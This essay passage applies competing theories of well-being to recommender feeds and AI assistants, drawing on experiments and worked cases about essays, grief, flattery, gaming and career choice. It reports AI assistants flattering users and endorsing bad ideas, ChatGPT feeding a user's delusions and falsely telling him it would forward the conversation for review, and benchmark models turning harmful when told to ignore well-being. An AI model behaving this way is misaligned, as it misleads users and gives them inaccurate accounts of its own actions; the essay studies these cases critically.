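Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can fail even if a company doesn't care about profit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

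In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and gains value from what it sees until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without thinking. Let v be an item's average value to the considered self while it is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the person could do with the time. The expected number of items in a visit, T, and the visit's expected net value, S, are:

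T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the period when the considered self is still interested. The second covers the later period, when only the impulsive self keeps the person watching. If S would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app.

Suppose Ruth watches short crime videos, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants to see five on average.

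| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

A company that kept making its videos more gripping would see Ruth's viewing double and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the level of p that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net value. If the company instead found videos that held Ruth's considered interest for longer, with p = 0 and q = 0.875, she would also watch eight per visit, for a net value of 8 instead of 2. The company couldn't use the length of her visits to distinguish these two cases.

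Gripping videos may also be better. If v rose by 0.8 for each unit of p, Ruth would be best off at p = 0.5, where she would watch six videos for a net value of 6. A company that maximised viewing would get her to watch nearly fourteen, again for a net value of zero.

In this model, whether people come back is better evidence that the platform benefits them than how long they stay, because the considered self decides when to visit. But we can't tell from return visits how much people benefit, since Ruth would come back whether a visit was worth 2 or 8. In real life, people also come back out of habit.

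The model relies on a disputed view of well-being. It counts only what the considered self values, which makes it close to an informed-desire theory. A hedonist would also count as good for Ruth whatever enjoyment she got from the videos she hadn't meant to watch.

### What YouTube and Facebook changed

In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run. YouTube later asked some viewers to rate videos and trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. The options in one survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" because people seldom give low marks. A desire theorist would prefer these ratings to watch time, because viewers have to stop and judge. But each rating covers only one video, and a viewer who enjoyed every video may still regret spending the evening watching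 them.

YouTube also lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent. After three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. If the company had tested the change for only two weeks, it would probably have dropped it.

Facebook tried something more ambitious in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. An objective-list theorist could approve of the aim, since most lists include friendship. But Facebook measured these interactions largely by comments, shares and reactions. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was at first worth one point and a substantial comment 30. Comments are an imperfect measure of friendship,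 since strangers also comment on insults. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get more comments.

To check whether the change had made people better off, the company also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, including a group whose ranking it had left unchanged for six months. It found no difference in general well-being between that group and the rest, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would probably have detected a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In another internal test that year, the number of people who said they were highly satisfied with Facebook rose by 0.5 per cent.

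This kind of comparison can't reveal the effect on publishers, because both groups read posts by the same newspapers and politicians. If those posts became angrier, both groups saw the change. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to get comments or shares.

Narrower changes have had clearer results. In 2022 Facebook began predicting which posts people would dismiss by clicking the cross. Users' answers about whether posts were worth their time improved by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to raise general well-being. These results support starting with specific harms, which people who hold different theories of well-being can agree to prevent.

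### What people say they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what those people said they wanted. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the top ten posts from the engagement-based feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user questions about each post.

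Compared with posts from the feed ordered by date, posts from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier (0.27) but also happier (0.12), so a hedonist would have to weigh one effect against the other. When asked whether they wanted to see more posts of each kind, users slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall (0.06), but they rated its political posts lower than the other feed's (0.18).

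Milli and colleagues then made a third feed for each person from the ten posts they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, more happiness and less hostility than the engagement-based feed. Hostility fell mainly because the new feed left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. A desire theorist could accept this result, but someone who thinks understanding other people is part of a good life might not. Each feed drew on only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a company with more posts to choose from might do better.

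### Leaving the platform or changing the feed

Two large experiments give an idea of how much users' well-being could improve. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid some people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and paid a comparison group $25 to stay off for only the first week. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of people who stayed on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election. Some of their five ranking algorithms favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that people in both parties would find valuable. Others added reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

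| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram | Changing the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 | 9,386 |
| Length | Five extra weeks | Five extra weeks | Up to six months |
| Mood or well-being | Better by 0.060 standard deviations | Better by 0.041 | No detectable change |
| Use | 9 minutes less a day on all phone apps | No clear change in total time on apps | Slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X |

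Allcott and colleagues asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, which are hedonic questions. The average gain was equivalent to about 4 per cent of people moving up one step on a five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations.

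People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with its rivals rather than with time with friends. Fewer than one per cent of the people invited took part. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, some of the same researchers found that people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier but knew less about the news. A hedonist would count this as a gain, while an objective-list theorist who values knowledge would also see a loss.

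Stray and colleagues measured well-being by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. For any single algorithm, they could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram. They also changed feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones.

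Hostility between supporters of the two parties did fall, by 0.027 standard deviations. That may be good for the country without being good for the people who became less hostile. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly when the algorithm added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The questions covered meaningful contact with others, learning something useful, and seeing upsetting or harmful posts. A designer would therefore judge these algorithms a success if they measured only political hostility, but a small failure if they measured only users' experiences.

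### What developers reward in an assistant

Developers of AI assistants also combine several signals into one score, mostly during training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Immediate approval was again a poor guide, since users had liked the new version in tests before its release. Its behaviour had seemed slightly off to some expert testers.

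OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came to do. This is close to a desire theory of well-being that counts only the user's desires about the task at hand. The company said it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In October it appointed a council of eight experts to advise it on well-being, but it remained responsible for the decisions.

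Later that month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a change to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. After the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses fell short of its standards. That figure does not measure changes in users' lives. Still, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all want fewer bad replies to someone in a crisis.

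Measuring a harm doesn't stop it unless someone acts on the result. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would send the conversation to OpenAI for review.

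Researchers at OpenAI and MIT also studied how chatbot use affects people, in a four-week trial published in 2025 (apparently the one Shi and colleagues later analysed). People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Either way, a company that treated heavy use as success would count many of its loneliest users as successes.

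Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its assistant Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and that people tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. This change in tone is a hedonic measure taken within a single conversation, and Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't show a lasting benefit. A conversation could leave someone sounding more positive and still fail the standard in *Who's in Charge?*, which is whether people act on their own values.

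Flourishing AI, a well-being benchmark released in 2025 by the technology company Gloo, scores a model's answers in seven areas, including relationships, health, happiness, character and faith. These areas amount to an objective list. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a weakness in one area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, six scores of 80 and one of 20 give 66 instead of 71. A hedonist who isn't religious could reasonably ask why a model should lose so many points for poor answers about faith. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72.

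HumaneBench, also from 2025, puts more weight on autonomy. It uses 800 scenarios to test whether models respect people's attention and support their long-term interests. When told to disregard users' well-being, about two thirds of the models began to behave harmfully. A company could therefore improve its model's score on such a test and then undo the improvement with one line of instructions. Like OpenAI's own evaluations, both benchmarks grade what a model writes and don't track how users' lives go.

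### Profit and paternalism

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It has stricter rules about self-harm and eating disorders, guides students towards answers instead of supplying them, and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the company evidently knows how to make its chatbot less harmful, but leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable.

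OpenAI could reply that adults are entitled to take more risks. This is a good defence of letting them read violent stories, but a weaker one of letting a chatbot imply that it loves them, since few adults would, on reflection, want to be misled about that. It is also unclear whether the teenage version is safe. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested it and found that it failed in five key areas.

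Profit and well-being conflict less often than Elgan's argument suggests. The new feeds that Stray and colleagues tested changed average use by less than half a minute a day on each platform. Facebook once removed some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A company that ran longer tests would sometimes find that the better feed was also more profitable.

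Longer tests wouldn't remove every conflict. Ruth keeps opening the video app when a visit is worth 2 to her, so the company could lose viewing time by offering her the five videos she wants. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to keep her watching than one that sells advertising, though it still needs her to renew.

If a company puts well-being first, some users will object that they never asked it to improve their lives. One reply is that every feed has to put something at the top, and that engagement-based ranking already steers people, sometimes towards posts they say they don't want. Making a change that users want isn't paternalistic, just as a host isn't being paternalistic when he takes away the crisps at a guest's request. But this reply doesn't cover changes that serve a goal users don't share. Stray and colleagues, whose own participants had agreed to take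 part in a study, accept that algorithms designed to change people's attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions.

Letting users choose through a setting doesn't fully answer the objection, because most people never change their settings, so whoever picks the default decides for a large share of users. Meta found that only 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that option on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

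A platform could instead ask new users to choose between a feed ordered by date, one ranked by engagement, and one of posts that people later said were worth their time. It could ask again after a month, once they had seen what each was like. Ruth might pick the most gripping crime videos for Friday nights and something calmer for the rest of the week.

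## Deciding everyday requests on which the theories conflict

A platform can give users a month to compare three feeds, but someone who asks an assistant for an essay or a compliment expects a reply within seconds. The designer has to decide in advance how the assistant should respond when hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists would give different advice. One workable procedure has five steps:

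1. Say what each theory recommends for this person.
2. Ask whether the theorists would still disagree if they agreed about everything that was going to happen. If they wouldn't, their conflict is about facts, and evidence could resolve it.
3. Look for a reply that all of them could accept, even if it is nobody's favourite.
4. Ask the user a question, but only if different answers would lead to different replies.
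5. Choose from the replies that remain. Rule out any that carry too high a risk of serious harm, weigh the rest by how likely each theory is to be true, and if the result is close, prefer a reply whose effects the person can undo.

For most requests, such as one for a train time, nobody disagrees at the first step, so the assistant can simply answer. The table shows the first step for five harder requests.

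| Request | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist | Disagreement within a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants an essay written | Write it, unless that leads to more stress later | Depends whether he mainly wants a free evening or to master the subject | Help him write it himself | Some list-makers care what he learns; Fletcher, who leaves out knowledge, would care what he achieves |
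| A bereaved woman asks if she could have saved her father | Comfort her, even with a falsehood | Tell her, if she really wants to know | Tell her the truth gently | Some desire theorists go by what she wants now, others by what she would want if she knew the answer |
| A man wants praise for a weak story | Praise it | Praise it, unless he wants to publish it | Tell him how to improve it | A follower of Mill might value the higher pleasure of writing well over the pleasure of a compliment |
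| A gamer wants to play more | Help, if he enjoys the extra hours | Help | Suggest something more worthwhile | Thomas Hurka counts success at a difficult game as a real achievement; other list-makers may call it trivial |
| A painter asks whether to leave a secure job | Stay, if money worries would spoil the painting | Leave, if painting matters most to her | Leave | List-makers disagree about whether a serious attempt has value if it fails |

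### A student's essay

Suppose a first-year student asks an AI to write his essay on the causes of the First World War. Theorists of well-being disagree about this request partly because they don't know what he would lose by not writing the essay himself. If he could learn as much by reading a finished essay, an objective-list theorist would have less reason to object.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known evidence, an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, some had a chatbot like ChatGPT, some had a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had only their notes and textbook. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then scored 17 per cent lower on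 the exam than students who had practised without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the loss on the exam.

Later experiments also found that the effect depends on how people use the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, and the others solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice round, which AI could have helped weaker participants to pass. When they fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who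 said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. These two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

The trial closest to the student's request is Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, in which 211 American undergraduates each had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. A week later they all took a test and wrote another essay without help. Students allowed to use AI the first time scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test. Those who had the AI do the work handed in first essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better, but their advantage on the second essay was only 0.02. Those who used it mainly for explanations did little better on the first essay and perhaps 0.22 better on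 the second, though this estimate is imprecise. Across the randomised experiments that Contractor and Reyes compare, AI raised learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, and the experiments that found losses were often ones where AI could do the practice for the learner.

Over a longer period, the losses may be much larger. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils for up to 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months. About four fifths of the users finished their homework suspiciously fast, and they accounted for most of the loss. Those who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little. Nobody assigned pupils to use AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school,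 so the true effect could be smaller.

This evidence removes much of the conflict. A hedonist has to weigh an easier evening against a harder exam, and a desire theorist has to consider whether the student wants to pass. Both could accept an assistant that explained the alliances of 1914, questioned the student's outline and commented on his draft. The student might also enjoy it, since students who were allowed AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial rated the task 13 per cent more enjoyable.

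The assistant should ask whether the student's course allows AI-written essays, because its reply depends on the answer. If the course allows them, and he still wants a finished essay after hearing what he might lose, theorists of well-being may disagree about values as well as facts. The stakes of one essay are low, and he can learn the material later, so the assistant can write it. If he asks for one every week, the assistant has more reason to bring up the alternative again.

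### A death that someone might have prevented

A woman's father complained of chest pain one evening. She took it for indigestion and gave him an antacid, and he died of a heart attack that night. She asks an AI assistant whether he would have lived if she had called an ambulance. Suppose the true answer is that he might well have lived.

This conflict is partly about facts and partly about values. A hedonist who wanted to reassure her with a lie would have to consider that she might read the doctor's report or ask a nurse, and then feel worse than before. If she never found out, a hedonist would have no reason to avoid the lie, but an objective-list theorist who valued knowledge would still object.

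The assistant can find common ground by separating what would have happened from whether she is to blame. It can truthfully say that an ambulance might have saved him but nobody can be sure, that people often mistake heart attacks for indigestion, and that she acted on what she knew that evening. A hedonist could accept this reply because much of it is comforting, and a desire theorist could accept it because it answers the user's question.

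Before going into detail, the assistant should ask whether she wants to go through the medical question now or would rather talk about her father. It should also share less than it knows at first, because she can always ask for survival rates later but can't forget them once she has read them. If she says that she doesn't want to live without him, the assistant should attend to her safety before the medical question.

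### Praise for a weak story

A man shows an assistant his first short story and asks it to call the story brilliant. The story has one good scene, but the plot is predictable and the characters all talk alike.

AI assistants tend to give people what they ask for. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

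Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

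In an exchange quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that strangers on a forum are a poor standard of comparison, because people flatter their friends too. Cheng and colleagues replied that they wanted to compare the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and that they got similar results with paid online workers instead of forum readers. They accept that nobody knows how friends would compare.

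In the experiment with 800 people, the comparison model disapproved of them, so its criticism could account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiment also had no group without AI, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, so it can't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice.

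Conlon and Schwardmann did include such a group. They gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which was much more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. The conversations still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected the reverse. An even more flattering chatbot reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no conversation. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so they may like some flattery but not want ever more of it.

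The most relevant evidence for the man with the story comes from a study of people's feelings over weeks of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it twelve times in three weeks. People felt better after each conversation with the flattering model than after one with the neutral model, but their general mood over the study was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others.

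A hedonist therefore can't assume that flattery makes people happier for long. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with a flattering model did not blame the other person in a conflict more than people who talked to a neutral model. This supports the suspicion that criticism from the disapproving model explains part of what Cheng and colleagues found. None of these researchers studied praise for creative work, which may have different effects.

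The assistant can ask the man what he plans to do with the story. If he wrote it for fun, the assistant can tell him what is good about the best scene and stop there. If he is about to pay to enter a competition, it should also tell him that the characters need different voices. All three theorists could accept either reply, although a hedonist might prefer that the assistant call the story brilliant if nobody else will read it.

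### More hours for a game

A 26-year-old man plays an online strategy game for twenty hours a week and asks an assistant to help him fit in thirty. The theorists first need to know what he would give up for the extra ten hours. If he would give up watching videos that he barely enjoys, even an objective-list theorist who thinks little of games might welcome the change, since the game is difficult and he plays it with friends. If he would give up sleep, a hedonist would expect his mood to suffer and might object sooner than the list theorist.

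The assistant should therefore ask what he would give up. It can then suggest cooking for several days at once, dropping the videos, and playing when his friends are online, and it can make sure the plan leaves him a minimum amount of sleep. Some objective list theorists would still prefer that he learn the piano. But he can go back to twenty hours whenever he likes, so the assistant has little reason to argue with him. It would have more reason to hesitate if he had asked it last month to help him play less. In that case, it should remind him and ask which request to follow.

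### Leaving a secure job

A 35-year-old woman works in the accounts department of a hospital and paints at weekends. She has sold a few pictures and saved enough to live on for a year. She asks an AI assistant whether she should resign and paint full time, and she wants its opinion, not just a list of considerations.

Suppose that her next five years can be scored from 0 to 100 under each theory, that the three scales are comparable, and that she has a 30 per cent chance of earning a living from painting. A hedonist might give a successful career as a painter 70 and a failed one 30, for an average of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42. A desire theorist might give them 90 and 30, and an objective-list theorist 90 and 40. She could also ask to work four days a week for a year and paint on the fifth. The scores are invented, and so are the designer's credences, shown in brackets.

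| Option | Hedonism (0.3) | Desire theory (0.3) | Objective list (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the job full time | 60 | 50 | 45 | 51 |
| Resign now | 42 | 48 | 55 | 49 |
| Work four days a week for a year | 56 | 56 | 52 | 54.4 |

If she could only stay or resign, the assistant would have almost no basis for an opinion. Staying scores two points higher, but the result would reverse if just over 0.07 of credence moved from hedonism to the objective list, or if her chance of success rose from 30 to just over 34 per cent.

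The four-day week is a much safer recommendation. Hedonism and the objective list theory each rank a different option first, but neither rates the four-day week much lower. Staying full time would come out ahead only if the credence in hedonism rose from 0.3 to about 0.62, with the other two theories keeping their relative weights. Resigning would come out ahead only if the credence in the objective list rose from 0.4 to about 0.79. The result also holds despite large errors in the exchange rate between the theories. Resigning would overtake the four-day week only if the list theory's points were worth at least 5.5 times as much as assumed.

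Her prospects matter more to the decision than the credences do. If the scores for the four-day week stayed the same, resigning would be the best option once her chance of success passed about 41 per cent. The actual threshold would be somewhat higher, because better prospects would also make the trial year more valuable. She would still do better to find out how well her paintings sell, which she could do during the trial year, than to study theories of well-being.

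If the hospital refuses a four-day week, the decision is close again and reversibility matters more. She can stay now and resign next spring, but if she resigns now she may not get her job back. That favours staying, unless a gallery has made her an offer that will expire. The assistant could suggest that she set a date to reconsider, so that she doesn't postpone the decision for ten years.

What she says before and after hearing the assistant's opinion may also change the scores. If she says she would be glad to have tried even if she failed, for example, the desire theorist's score for a failed career would rise above 30.

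### Whether honesty, consent and respect are enough

A critic might say that the assistant needs no theory of well-being to decide these requests, and that it should tell the truth, do nothing to people that they haven't agreed to, and let adults run their own lives.

These principles settle two of the five requests. Honesty rules out calling the weak story brilliant, but if the man asks to hear only about its strengths, the assistant can do that without lying. Respect favors helping the gamer, because he is an adult who wants help with his own free time. The assistant would have reason to hold back only if he were risking serious harm to himself or had asked for conflicting things.

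Honesty and respect for the student's choice only partly settle how the assistant should respond. If his course forbids AI-written essays, writing one would help him deceive his teacher, and the assistant can refuse for that reason alone. If the course allows them, writing the essay and coaching him are equally honest. Respect for his choice is a reason to write the essay if he insists, but it doesn't determine which kind of help to offer first. He would probably learn more from coaching, but that is a reason to offer it first only if learning is good for him or leads to something that is.

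Honesty also rules out lying to the bereaved woman, and consent is a reason to ask how much she wants to know. But she may say she isn't sure. The assistant then has to judge whether the details would help her or only hurt her, which is a question about her well-being.

The painter's request remains unsettled because, although everyone agrees that the decision is hers, she has asked which life would be better for her. An assistant could avoid answering by listing advantages and disadvantages, but it would still have to choose what to list first, such as her pension or her paintings.

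Consent also settles little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best. After three short conversations, they couldn't know how several weeks of flattery might affect their satisfaction with the people around them. A developer could tell them about that finding before they choose.
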